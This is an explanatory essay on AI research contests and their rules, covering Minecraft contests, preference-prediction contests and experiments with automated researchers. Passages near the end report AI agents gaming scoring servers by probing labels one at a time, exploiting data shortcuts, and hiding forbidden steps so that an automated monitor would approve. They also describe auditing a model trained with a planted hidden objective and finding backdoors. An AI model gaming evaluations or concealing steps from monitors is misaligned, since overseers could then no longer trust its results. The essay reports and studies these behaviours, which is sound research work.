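The claim that it is hard to write a reward for some tasks has held up fairly well. None of the leading entries relied on a hand-written reward for the BASALT tasks. NotYourRL's automatic preferences came closest, but they did not help. Ryu and colleagues did write pass-or-fail criteria. In the waterfall task, the agent had to empty its bucket and end with the waterfall in view. But an ugly waterfall passes this test as easily as a beautiful one. GoUp's agent shows how much such a test leaves out. The judges were much more disappointed by its choice of location and picture than impressed by its waterfalls.

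The claim that scripting takes more work than learning did not hold for houses. GoUp's scripts built a house in ten of 11 worlds in 2022, and four years later none of the learned agents that Ryu and colleagues tested built one. The claim looks much stronger for caves, where learned agents caught up with GoUp during the contest and have since overtaken it. Scripts also break easily. GoUp's agent sometimes emptied its bucket, ended up underwater and stopped moving, whereas Mirror had learned from human players how to get out. Nobody recorded how many hours GoUp spent on its scripts, so we cannot know whether a learning system would have taken less work. Language models can now write much of this code, so scripting takes less work than it did in 2022.

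Even if scripting takes more work than learning, open rules won't necessarily favour learning. Shah had made an exception for people willing to spend a very large amount of time, and a contest with prizes attracts such people. The BASALT rules made this worse by limiting training to four days and live feedback to 10 hours, while letting entrants write code throughout each contest, which lasted three or four months. A fairer test of the organisers' claim would also have limited programming time, although such a limit would be very hard to enforce.

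Shah's prediction that scripts would not suffice was correct in the sense that GoUp finished far below the human players and nobody solved the four tasks. But a contest ranks its entrants against one another, so GoUp only had to beat agents that could hardly build anything. The proposal had also envisaged harder tasks over time, which would have forced script writers to start again. The 2022 contest instead reused the same four tasks, so any team could have started writing its scripts a year early.

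## Rules that forbid unintended methods

The older, related MineRL Diamond contests, which ran from 2019 to 2021, had much stricter rules than BASALT. Agents had to find a diamond in Minecraft, and the main track did not let teams write the agent's behaviour by hand. The intended technique was reinforcement learning that used human demonstrations so that agents needed little practice. A programmed reward already defined the goal, so the demonstrations only sped up learning.

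Each attempt began in a random place with no tools and lasted up to 15 minutes. To mine a diamond, an agent had to chop a tree, turn the wood into planks and then a wooden pickaxe, and work up through stone and iron tools. It earned points the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. A perfect attempt scored 1,571, and an agent that got only as far as stone scored 35.

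A script suits much of this task because the items come in a nearly fixed order. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) point out in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that a single if-then statement can handle crafting once the agent has the materials. A learning agent needs this step only once per attempt and can easily miss it, as with praying in NetHack.

### What each rule blocked

In 2019 the organisers asked teams not to rely "heavily" on human knowledge of the game, according to *Competition rules*, a copy of the rules on the contest forum. In 2020 they dropped "heavily" and tightened the details. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* rules page gives examples of what teams could and could not do:

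| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Extra reward for approaching things that look like trees | Extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations |
| Switching to another trained policy when the agent has a certain item | A controller that learns when to switch |
| A hand-written filter that finds edges in the picture | Rescaling the observations using averages from the data |

The ban on hand-written rewards stopped programmers from guiding the agent to the diamond step by step. An agent that gets points for walking towards trees learns from its programmer that trees matter, whereas a curious agent has to discover this itself. The ban on hand-chosen switching stopped teams from training several small skills separately and scripting when the agent used each one. Teams also could not add combined actions, such as "walk forward for 2 seconds".

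These rules were hard to enforce in 2019. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a committee spent more hours than expected reading code for violations. The top nine teams all simplified the set of actions, for instance by removing ones that experts rarely used. The organisers thought teams were putting too much of their own knowledge into this step.

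In 2020 they therefore hid what the actions meant. Instead of commands such as "attack" or "craft planks", an agent had to send 64 numbers, which a neural network in the contest software decoded into a command. The agent's inventory also reached it as 64 numbers. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, explain how they trained an encoder g, which turns an action into numbers, and a decoder f, which turns numbers back into an action. The training minimised

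L = E_y[d(f(g(y)), y) + h(g(y))] + E_z[h(f(z))]

Here y is a real action, z is a random list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and d measures how much an action changes when the networks encode and decode it. The penalty h is zero within its permitted range and grows outside it, so an encoded value of 1.3 adds 0.3. Keeping d small ensures that agents can still perform every action. The last term ensures that any numbers an agent sends decode to something close to a valid action.

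A programmer can't easily write "if you have three logs, craft planks" when neither the logs nor the command has a readable name. Most leading teams responded by using k-means clustering to group recorded human actions with similar numbers, then gave the agent one action per group to choose from. The team HelloWorld first separated the actions that changed the inventory from those that didn't, then made 30 groups of each. This recovers some of the hidden meaning from the demonstrations rather than from a programmer's knowledge of Minecraft. The organisers used k-means in their own example agents.

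Another rule limited training to eight million steps in the game. At 20 steps per second, that is about 111 hours of play, or roughly 450 full-length attempts. The limit kept teams from winning just by practicing more. Unlike the bans on human knowledge, it was easy to enforce, because software can count steps.

In the final round, teams submitted only their training code. The organisers deleted large files that might contain an already trained agent, then trained every entry themselves in unfamiliar worlds, with new textures and a new encoding of the actions. A script that had stored the numbers for "craft planks" under the old encoding would now send the wrong command, whereas BASALT's retraining check had no effect on scripts. A similar late change might have broken many of the rules in the NetHack scripts.

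The organisers did not recode the picture on the screen, so a program could still look for certain shapes or colours. A team could also have written a routine that tried each action at the start and identified it by its effect. The rules forbade any attempt to get around the recoding, but enforcing them depended on somebody noticing the attempt in the code.

Restricting methods also does not fix a faulty score. AIcrowd's *Announcement* of the first-round scores in 2019 reports that several entries had earned rewards that should have been impossible because older versions of the software let agents collect the same rewards repeatedly. The organisers re-ran the top entries that had used those versions and gave every team five more submissions.

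### The same task with and without the restrictions

In 2021 the organisers kept the restricted contest as a research track and added an introductory track that allowed scripts, custom rewards and unlimited training. Teams in the new track submitted only the trained agent. It had readable observations and actions, but still had to play through the normal interface in unfamiliar worlds.

The top three entries averaged 479.3 in the unrestricted track and 48.5 in the first round of the restricted one. Several teams entered both, which allows a closer comparison:

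| Team | Unrestricted | Restricted, first round | Restricted, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | Not in the top ten |

WinOrGoHome won the unrestricted track with reinforcement learning rather than a script. The team designed 20 useful actions and blocked some of them when they made no sense in the game. It wrote a more detailed reward and gave the agent a running count of every item it had collected. The team trained the agent on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted track's limit. The agent found a diamond in 21 of 100 attempts, whereas no agent had found one in the two earlier contests.

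X3, a team from Tencent, came second with an agent that was mostly a script. It used a behaviour tree, a hand-written plan that checks conditions in a fixed order to decide what to do next. Hand-written colour detectors helped it recognise certain blocks and avoid dying. The team trained the agent only to chop trees, by imitation, because finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of its attempts and found a diamond in 10%.

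Scripts do not explain the tenfold gap between the tracks. The winner used hand-made actions and rewards, but its agent learned when to use those actions, and it beat the mostly scripted runner-up by about 200 points. The winning agent also had far more practice, with 2.5 billion frames compared with eight million. At the Minecraft software's top speed of about 300 steps per second, a single copy would need about 96 days to play the larger number and under eight hours to play the smaller.

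The tracks also differed in several other ways, including the readable inventory and the freedom to train on any hardware. To separate the causes, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for example by training WinOrGoHome's agent for only eight million steps. Freedom alone doesn't guarantee a large improvement either, since PA-P scored only about a quarter more without the restrictions.

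Scripts probably helped a lot with crafting. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, many of the restricted agents failed to make the wooden pickaxe, which requires the player to place a crafting table, look at it and choose the right action. The leading unrestricted agent had no similar drop in success at that step.

### What the restrictions achieved

Teams on the restricted track made progress on the intended technique. HelloWorld scored 39.55 in the 2020 final, and X3 scored 76.97 a year later under much the same rules. X3 also beat the 2019 winner's score of 61.61, even though the 2019 teams had worked with readable actions.

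The two entries also differed in how much they relied on people's knowledge of the game. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how HelloWorld divided the task into five parts, such as chopping trees and digging stone, and prepared a separate agent for each. The rules barred a program that switched agents according to the reward, so the team trained a scheduler to predict from the agent's situation which of the five should act.

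HelloWorld made the scheduler's training examples by cutting the human demonstrations at points such as the moment when a player had enough logs for the later tools. The organisers allowed this because the team used the demonstrations to set the number of logs. But the finished scheduler did much the same job as the forbidden if-then rule, and people had chosen the five parts.

X3 automated more of this. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes X3's procedure for finding sub-tasks from the rewards in the demonstrations. The procedure made a separate sub-task of each stretch where players usually took a long time to earn the next reward, and merged neighbouring steps with quick rewards into one. A controller then learned to recognise the current stage from the recoded inventory. The same procedure could in principle divide up another game, as the organisers wanted, though they acknowledged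 that choosing to divide the task at all reflects what entrants know about Minecraft.

### Lost entrants and a withdrawn first place

The restrictions made the contest harder to enter. In the 2020 final, only seven teams scored anything, and HelloWorld's agent collected no logs in 72 of its 200 attempts. Participants told the organisers in 2021 that getting started had been too difficult in earlier years. Sign-ups fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021.

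These figures don't prove that the rules drove people away. The number of teams doubled in 2020, when the organisers introduced the recoding, and the number of people kept falling in 2021 despite the easier track. But those who entered in 2021 made 1,190 submissions, compared with 490 the year before. The organisers had also added tutorials and a workshop, which may have contributed to the increase.

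Despite these checks, the organisers later disqualified the winner of the 2020 contest for breaking the rules, as Kanervisto and colleagues note in their account of the 2021 contest. The team, cit-ec.de, had won the final with 72.51, nearly twice HelloWorld's score. Guss and colleagues describe its entry as a network that learned to pick out rewarding objects, such as tree trunks, without anyone labelling them, which sounds like the kind of method the organisers were hoping for. Kanervisto and colleagues don't name the rule it broke, and Mao and colleagues simply list HelloWorld first.

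It matters which rule the team broke. If the team wrote part of the agent's behaviour by hand, the recoding failed at its main purpose. If it broke a rule about data or disclosure, the score might still be evidence about the technique. Retraining evidently didn't prevent the breach, because the organisers themselves had trained the agent that scored 72.51.

The withdrawal also lowers the contest's average score. Guss and colleagues report that the top nine final scores averaged 16.42, down from 25.84 in 2019. Without cit-ec.de, the 2020 average is about 8.4, so the original figure was about twice as high as it should have been as a measure of what agents could achieve under the new rules.

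### Enforcing rules after the scores are in

Borderline rulings are especially contentious when they decide who gets a large prize. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended on Kaggle in 2020, offered $1 million for programs that recognise manipulated videos. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020) reports that Facebook rejected the entries of the top two teams in the preliminary standings because the teams had used outside data that the rules did not allow.

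As in the ASHRAE energy contest, teams could use outside data if they shared it with the other entrants in time. The first-place team, All Faces Are Real, used a public collection of faces and another it had made from YouTube videos licensed for commercial use. According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle accepted that it had followed the rule on outside data but found that it had broken a separate rule on documenting winning entries. They asked the team for permission from the people in the pictures, whom it had no way of identifying.

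Entrants had asked about outside data during the contest, and one question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. An answer during the contest would have given the team All Faces Are Real time to train on other data. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists the team seventh in the final ranking. Facebook may have had good reasons to protect the people in the videos, but the dispute was about permissions, not how well the program detected deepfakes, so the final ranking no longer showed which team's detector had scored best.

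The Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 was a contest for agents built on language models, and its organisers combined a ban with a numerical test. The agents played four games, including *Super Mario* and *StarCraft II*. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* gives four grounds for disqualification:

- writing routes, coordinates or other behaviour specifically for the public test games
- adding high-level actions beyond the functions the organisers had supplied
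- using forbidden outside tools
- submitting an entry that the organisers could not reproduce or verify

The ban on new actions resembles the Diamond rule against combined actions. If a team can add an action called "finish the level", the language model only has to choose that action, and a script plays the level.

The organisers also gave an entry zero for any game in which it used its language model less than a required minimum. They wanted to exclude agents whose decisions came mainly from rules or classical solvers. Three of the six prize-winning teams lost their score in at least one game under this rule, but one of them still won the open track. Removing scores game by game, instead of disqualifying whole entries, let the organisers reward the parts of an entry that did use the technique.

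But the amount of use is a poor measure of how much a model contributes. A team could ask its model for advice at every step and ignore the answers, while a good agent might consult the model only at a few important moments and fall below the required minimum. A minimum for human feedback would have the same weakness, since a team can collect thousands of comparisons and then let a script make the decisions.

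### Bans, separate tracks and prizes

A ban is useful if the organisers already know which technique they want to develop. The restricted Diamond track showed that X3 improved on HelloWorld, but it could not show that a mostly scripted agent would score several times as much. Even organisers who pay for careful inspections may miss a violation. Entrants can also follow the rules and still build in their own knowledge, as HelloWorld did with its five parts.

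Separate tracks show how much the restrictions reduce performance. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running an easier track alongside the restricted one because it attracts newcomers and gives a fairer comparison of scripts and learned agents. They suggest ending the easier track earlier or offering larger prizes in the restricted one, so that strong teams don't all stay in the easier track. However, organisers have to evaluate two sets of entries and still police the restricted track. If the rules define the required method loosely, a team can qualify with a small learned component. The winner of NetHack's neural-network track, for example, was largely a script, whereas Flatland's tracks separated reinforcement learning from planning.

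Discretionary prizes take the least work of the three to run because the organisers don't have to define what is allowed. They can also reward work that a ranking would discourage. In 2019 the Diamond organisers gave their main research prize to the second-placed team, whose agent learned entirely from demonstrations. The runner-up prize went to the ninth-placed team, which used reinforcement learning without human data. Milani and colleagues hoped that such awards would encourage teams to explore more widely, even if their scores suffered.

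BASALT's research prizes rewarded what experts found interesting. The advisers had no way to tell how much each part of an entry had contributed to the agent's performance. A team could therefore have won a research prize with an elegant reward model that had little effect on its agent, and even an honest team might not have known this.

For a contest like BASALT, running two tracks looks better than a ban alone. An open track would show whether the tasks need human feedback, and a restricted one would give teams that are good at scripting a reason to work on learning as well, as X3 did. Recoding the actions would make GoUp's house-building script very hard to write, but it would also create a serious problem, because VPT, the network that the 2022 entrants received, produces ordinary key presses and mouse movements. The organisers would have had to retrain VPT on recoded actions or give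 up the starting point they had invited teams to improve with human feedback.

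## Contests on preference prediction, weak supervision and planted behaviour

BASALT entrants who wanted to use a reward model had to collect people's comparisons, train the reward model on them, and train an agent on its scores. A contest can test the middle step alone by supplying the comparisons and asking entrants only to predict them. Kaggle hosted two such contests in 2024 and 2025, both using votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena.

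### Predicting which answer people prefer

LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes in the first contest. Entrants received over 55,000 conversations with people's votes, and their entries were tested on another 25,000. LMSYS hoped that good predictors would help chatbots adapt to their users, and that the contest would be a testbed for reward models. It also wanted to learn what people value in an answer besides correctness.

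For each pair of answers, an entry gave three probabilities: that the visitor had preferred the first answer, preferred the second, or called a tie. Two deliberately bad entries by Lee (2024), in *Kaggle August 2024*, show how heavily the log-loss scoring penalised confident errors. One gave a randomly chosen outcome a probability of 100%. Its log-loss was 23.781, which put it 1,717th out of 1,719. The other spread the probability over the three outcomes at random and had a log-loss of 1.349, compared with about 1.10 for equal probabilities. Entrants therefore had to predict how divided people would be as well as which answer they would favour. A good reward model does this too, since a small gap between two Bradley-Terry scores means a nearly even split.

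The winner fine-tuned two large language models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and used them to train a much smaller one with nine billion. This is called distillation. Suppose a visitor voted for answer B, but a large model puts the probabilities at 45% for A, 40% for B and 15% for a tie. Ordinary training would teach the small model only that B won. Distillation also teaches it that the vote could easily have gone the other way, by penalising it for departing from the large model's probabilities. The penalty is

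D = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where the p_i are the large model's probabilities and the q_i the small model's. If the small model gives B 80% and the other two outcomes 10% each, the penalty is about 0.46. It falls to zero if the two models agree.

Golubev explains in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that the winner split the training data in five ways, distilled a version of the small model for each split, and averaged the fine-tuned layers of all five into one model. Golubev, who works for the computing company Nebius, also competed and came 33rd.

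The winner also trained on about 200,000 extra examples that others had found and posted publicly, nearly four times as many as LMSYS had supplied. Lee calls this a leak of the data source and says the problem is common on Kaggle. But extra examples leak the answers only if they include the test conversations or reveal something about them, and Lee gives no evidence that these did. Otherwise, they were just more human feedback. The extra data still makes the win harder to interpret, because a rival with the same data and less ingenuity might have done nearly as well. According to Lee, the winner credited distillation.

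LMSYS had asked for accurate predictions, so this was an ordinary win, but it is weaker evidence about reward models. An entry could use both answers together, whereas a reward model usually scores one at a time. The test also contained only answers from existing chatbots. Training pushes an agent towards whatever the reward model rates most highly, which may be something no chatbot had produced when people voted. NotYourRL's reward model in BASALT, for example, predicted its comparisons well but did not visibly improve the agent. The ranking also gave entrants no reason to study what people value in an answer, which was LMSYS's other question, because a nine-billion-parameter model can predict votes without anyone understanding how.

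The second contest ran from November 2024 to February 2025, with a prize fund of $50,000. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, organised it with LMSYS and Kaggle. Entrants had to build "auto-raters", models that can stand in for human judges, using conversations in many languages. The organisers warned that a general language model asked to judge answers tends to favour the answer it sees first, the longer answer, and answers it wrote itself.

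Training on human votes should reduce the preference for the first answer, provided the voters don't share it. The preference for length is harder to remove, because if voters like long answers, an accurate predictor has to rate them higher. An entry could therefore win this contest by learning a bias that its organisers had listed as a flaw. Scoring the entries on votes cast after the deadline would not help, because the new voters would probably have the same tastes.

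### Training a strong model with a weak one

Votes are a poor guide if people can't tell which answer is right, and this may happen more often as AI systems become able to answer questions beyond their users' knowledge. Researchers study the problem with weak-to-strong training, in which a small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A larger, stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers check whether it does the task better than the weak model.

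They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65% with the weak model's labels, the PGR is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. If it reaches 80%, the PGR is 1. Because the formula uses only these three accuracies, a team that got the correct labels from another source could also score 1, and its PGR would not measure how well a model learns from a weak supervisor.

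Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced this measure in 2023, pointed out that it can also mislead in a subtler way, which they called pretraining leakage. A language model first trains on a vast amount of text, which includes people solving problems much like those in the test. The strong model may therefore already be able to do the task, and training on the weak labels may only teach it which of its abilities to use. If an AI system works on problems that no person can solve, its training text will contain no human solutions to them, and weak supervision might then work much less well than in experiments.

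### Automated researchers as entrants

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the results of an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. The experiment was much like an open-method contest, because the agents could try almost anything and a server scored the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the design.

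Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel as agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two other tasks were to check solutions to maths problems and to check computer code. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions to the server any number of times and got back a PGR each time. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

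Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had.

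The comparison with people is somewhat unequal, since the researchers tuned methods from earlier papers while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' score also comes from a test set they used for feedback throughout. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned it into a validation set, which researchers use to make choices during development.

### Scoring without the supervisor

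On the other two tasks, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak model's labels. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model always choose that answer. In coding, agents wrote and ran tests for the programs they were supposed to judge, then labelled the programs based on the results.

Running a program is a good way to check it, and probably better than asking a tiny language model. This agent had the best solution for someone who just needs to find faulty code. But the experiment was meant to help with cases where no such test exists, and the method would be useless there.

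Another shortcut in the coding task resembles the use of patient numbers in the breast cancer contest. Wen and colleagues had used several language models to write the programs, so that the style of a single model wouldn't affect the results. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, then found which groups contained more correct programs. The researchers had made sure that half the programs at each level of difficulty were correct, so that difficulty wouldn't indicate whether a program was correct, but they had not thought to do the same for each model.

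Agents also exploited the scoring server. For a case with two possible labels, an agent could submit each label in turn, leave its other predictions unchanged, and see which label gave the higher PGR. Some agents did this for the five cases they were least sure about. Whitehill used the same weakness to infer the answers in the cervix contest. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the copy with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

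Limiting submissions did little to prevent this, because the agents planned their submissions more carefully. The exploits disappeared only at a limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, and a limit that strict would also slow down honest research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, says the company detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, but it does not explain how. Nobody on the team had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods only on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and kept maths and coding for testing whether those methods worked on other tasks.

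Testing on unfamiliar data is the usual way to expose a shortcut, but it often failed here. Each task had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on this set too. A shortcut can work reliably on new data without using the intended technique. The most common answer may well be right in another collection of maths problems, and running a program works whether the program is easy or hard.

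### Did the methods carry over?

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task on maths and coding, adjusting only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

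This failure suggests that pretraining leakage matters in practice. Several of the agents' methods worked by drawing out what the strong model already knew. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, went through these steps:

1. It asked the untrained strong model to compare each pair of answers, using several wordings and both orders, and recorded how strongly the model leaned towards one of them.
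2. It estimated how often the weak model's label was likely to be right for a pair of that kind.
3. It combined the two by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. It trained the strong model on the corrected labels, then used the trained model's predictions to correct them again.

Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better, while the weak model labels B as better and is right 70% of the time on such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

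(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model had leaned towards A by only 55%, the result would have been about 0.34 and the supervisor's label would have stood. The method can therefore correct mistakes only where the strong model already has a fairly firm and accurate opinion. Wen and colleagues had deliberately allowed methods of this kind, so using one was not cheating. But its score partly measures what the strong model had picked up from its training text, and on a problem that was new to everyone, it might have little to work with.

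Wen and colleagues also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the ones in the experiment. It improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. The model's leanings on the new data were too weak to correct many labels. The team had measured them in only one simple way, however, and thinks a better measurement might help. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it scored 0.78, while another method scored 0.97. The higher-scoring method may not have been tried on a model that large.

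### Tighter rules for the next experiment

The company's next study of this kind used a different task and much stricter checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, such as deceiving users or flattering them. Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour. An agent's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

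(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

This has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the optimum. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would get 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6. The agents therefore couldn't give up on a benchmark, whereas teams in the first Virtual Cell Challenge could give up on one of the three metrics and still win.

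Before an agent could train a model, it had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. The agent then submitted the trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it could not work out test answers one at a time. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They withheld one benchmark for each kind of behaviour and never told the agents it existed.

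The best methods achieved between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting badly specified goals) of the possible improvement on the target benchmarks. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of behaviour. This is better evidence than the 0.97 in the earlier study because the agents received no scores on the hidden benchmarks.

The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. Chen and colleagues advise against reading this as a direct contest between people and AI, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them.

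Chen and colleagues still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmarks. Others concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that the monitor would approve the method. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. The 2.4% figure also can't be compared directly with the result of the earlier experiment, which used a different task and an older model.

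### Searching for a planted objective

Some contests ask entrants to discover what a model has learned instead of training one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigate the model. They called this contest an auditing game.

Marks and colleagues planted the objective by first training the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models. According to one of these, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if chocolate spoils the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

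Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included provoking odd behaviour, searching the training data, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For interpretability they had sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or idea.

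The game is good evidence that auditors do better with more access. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the teams that could look inside the model could also read its training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. A team that noticed the chocolate could search the data for it. Sparse autoencoders may well help people find such documents faster, but a keyword search can also find them. Training data would probably not describe an objective that a model acquired by accident. To find out what interpretability tools add, organisers could plant an objective without describing it in any document, or give some teams the model's internals without the training data and others the data alone.

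Organisers who plant several behaviours at once can leave another kind of clue. In a 2024 contest, entrants searched for backdoors, secret triggers that make a model misbehave, which had been planted in language models during training on human feedback. The models had a common origin, so some of the leading entrants looked for the backdoors by comparing the models with each other. An auditor with only one suspect model could not make that comparison.

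## How to test whether human feedback caused the score

When an entry wins a contest on learning from human feedback, it is tempting to conclude that learning from human feedback works. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The score reflects how well the entry did the task.
2. The same entry would have scored lower without the feedback.
3. The difference came from what people wanted, and not from the extra data or training that came with their feedback.
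4. Feedback would help in the same way on other tasks, including ones that nobody can script.

Careful judging can support premise 1, but a ranking is no evidence for premises 2 to 4. If a team could have solved the task without feedback, premise 2 may be false, in which case there is no difference to explain and nothing to carry over to other tasks. A team can do this by writing a script, and sometimes an agent can pick up the goal from its environment without one.

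### Environments that reveal the goal

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without any reward from the environment. Each agent tried to predict what it would see next and earned a reward for being wrong, which drove it towards unfamiliar situations. The agents outscored a random agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. In a few games they did about as well as agents trained on the game's own score.

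In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The ball's path becomes harder to predict as more bricks disappear. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play and collects points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging games so that exploring leads the player through the task.

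Beating a random agent is a low bar, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents did worse than a random one. The study also found that knowing when a game has ended can give away much of the goal, which organisers can easily overlook. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score if it is rewarded with one point for every step it stays alive. Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-game signal from their agents.

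Staying alive also explains the Hopper result that BASALT's organisers cited. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, were studying a form of imitation in which a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert. The agent's reward is

r = −log(1 − D)

Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for every step whatever it did. In Hopper, an attempt ends when the simulated robot falls over, so an agent that hops for 1,000 steps receives ten times as much reward as one that falls after 100. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of an expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, although the experimenters had thinned out the demonstrations used for cloning to make imitation harder.

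The same reward formula can make feedback look useless. When a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an agent with this reward formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, because it got more reward by delaying.

Recorded data can reveal the goal too. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed sets of recordings, with no further practice. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many standard datasets the agents still did well, and some did better than with the true rewards. These training methods discourage an agent from entering situations that the recordings don't cover. People often stop recording when a robot falls or a run goes wrong, so long recordings mostly contain good behaviour. An agent that tries to stay within the recordings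 for as long as possible will then behave well, even if its rewards are wrong.

The wording of a task may be enough to raise a language model's score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model on maths prompts with random text in place of the question, and assigned rewards by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. The prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Removing that instruction made the results very different.

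### Runs without feedback

The most direct test of premise 2 is to train the same system without the feedback. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this to find out which standard tasks were suitable for studying reward models. They trained agents from recordings on 17 tasks with the true reward, with zeros, and with the average reward at every step. If T is the score with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst scores from zeros, the constant reward and random actions, their measure of how much the true reward mattered was

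max(T − B, 0) / (T − W)

Three of the tasks show how much this varied:

| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random actions | How much the reward mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Half-cheetah, medium recordings | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium recordings | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

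Shin and colleagues chose five of the 17 tasks, using a threshold of 20%. They rejected the half-cheetah task in the table. On that task, a reward model trained on comparisons later did 103% as well as the true reward, but the constant reward did 97% as well, so the 103% alone is weak evidence that the reward model helped.

Organisers have to decide what to remove. If they remove only the comparisons, they test only the effect of the comparisons. If they remove the demonstrations too, the agent may still have learned from people earlier, as VPT had.

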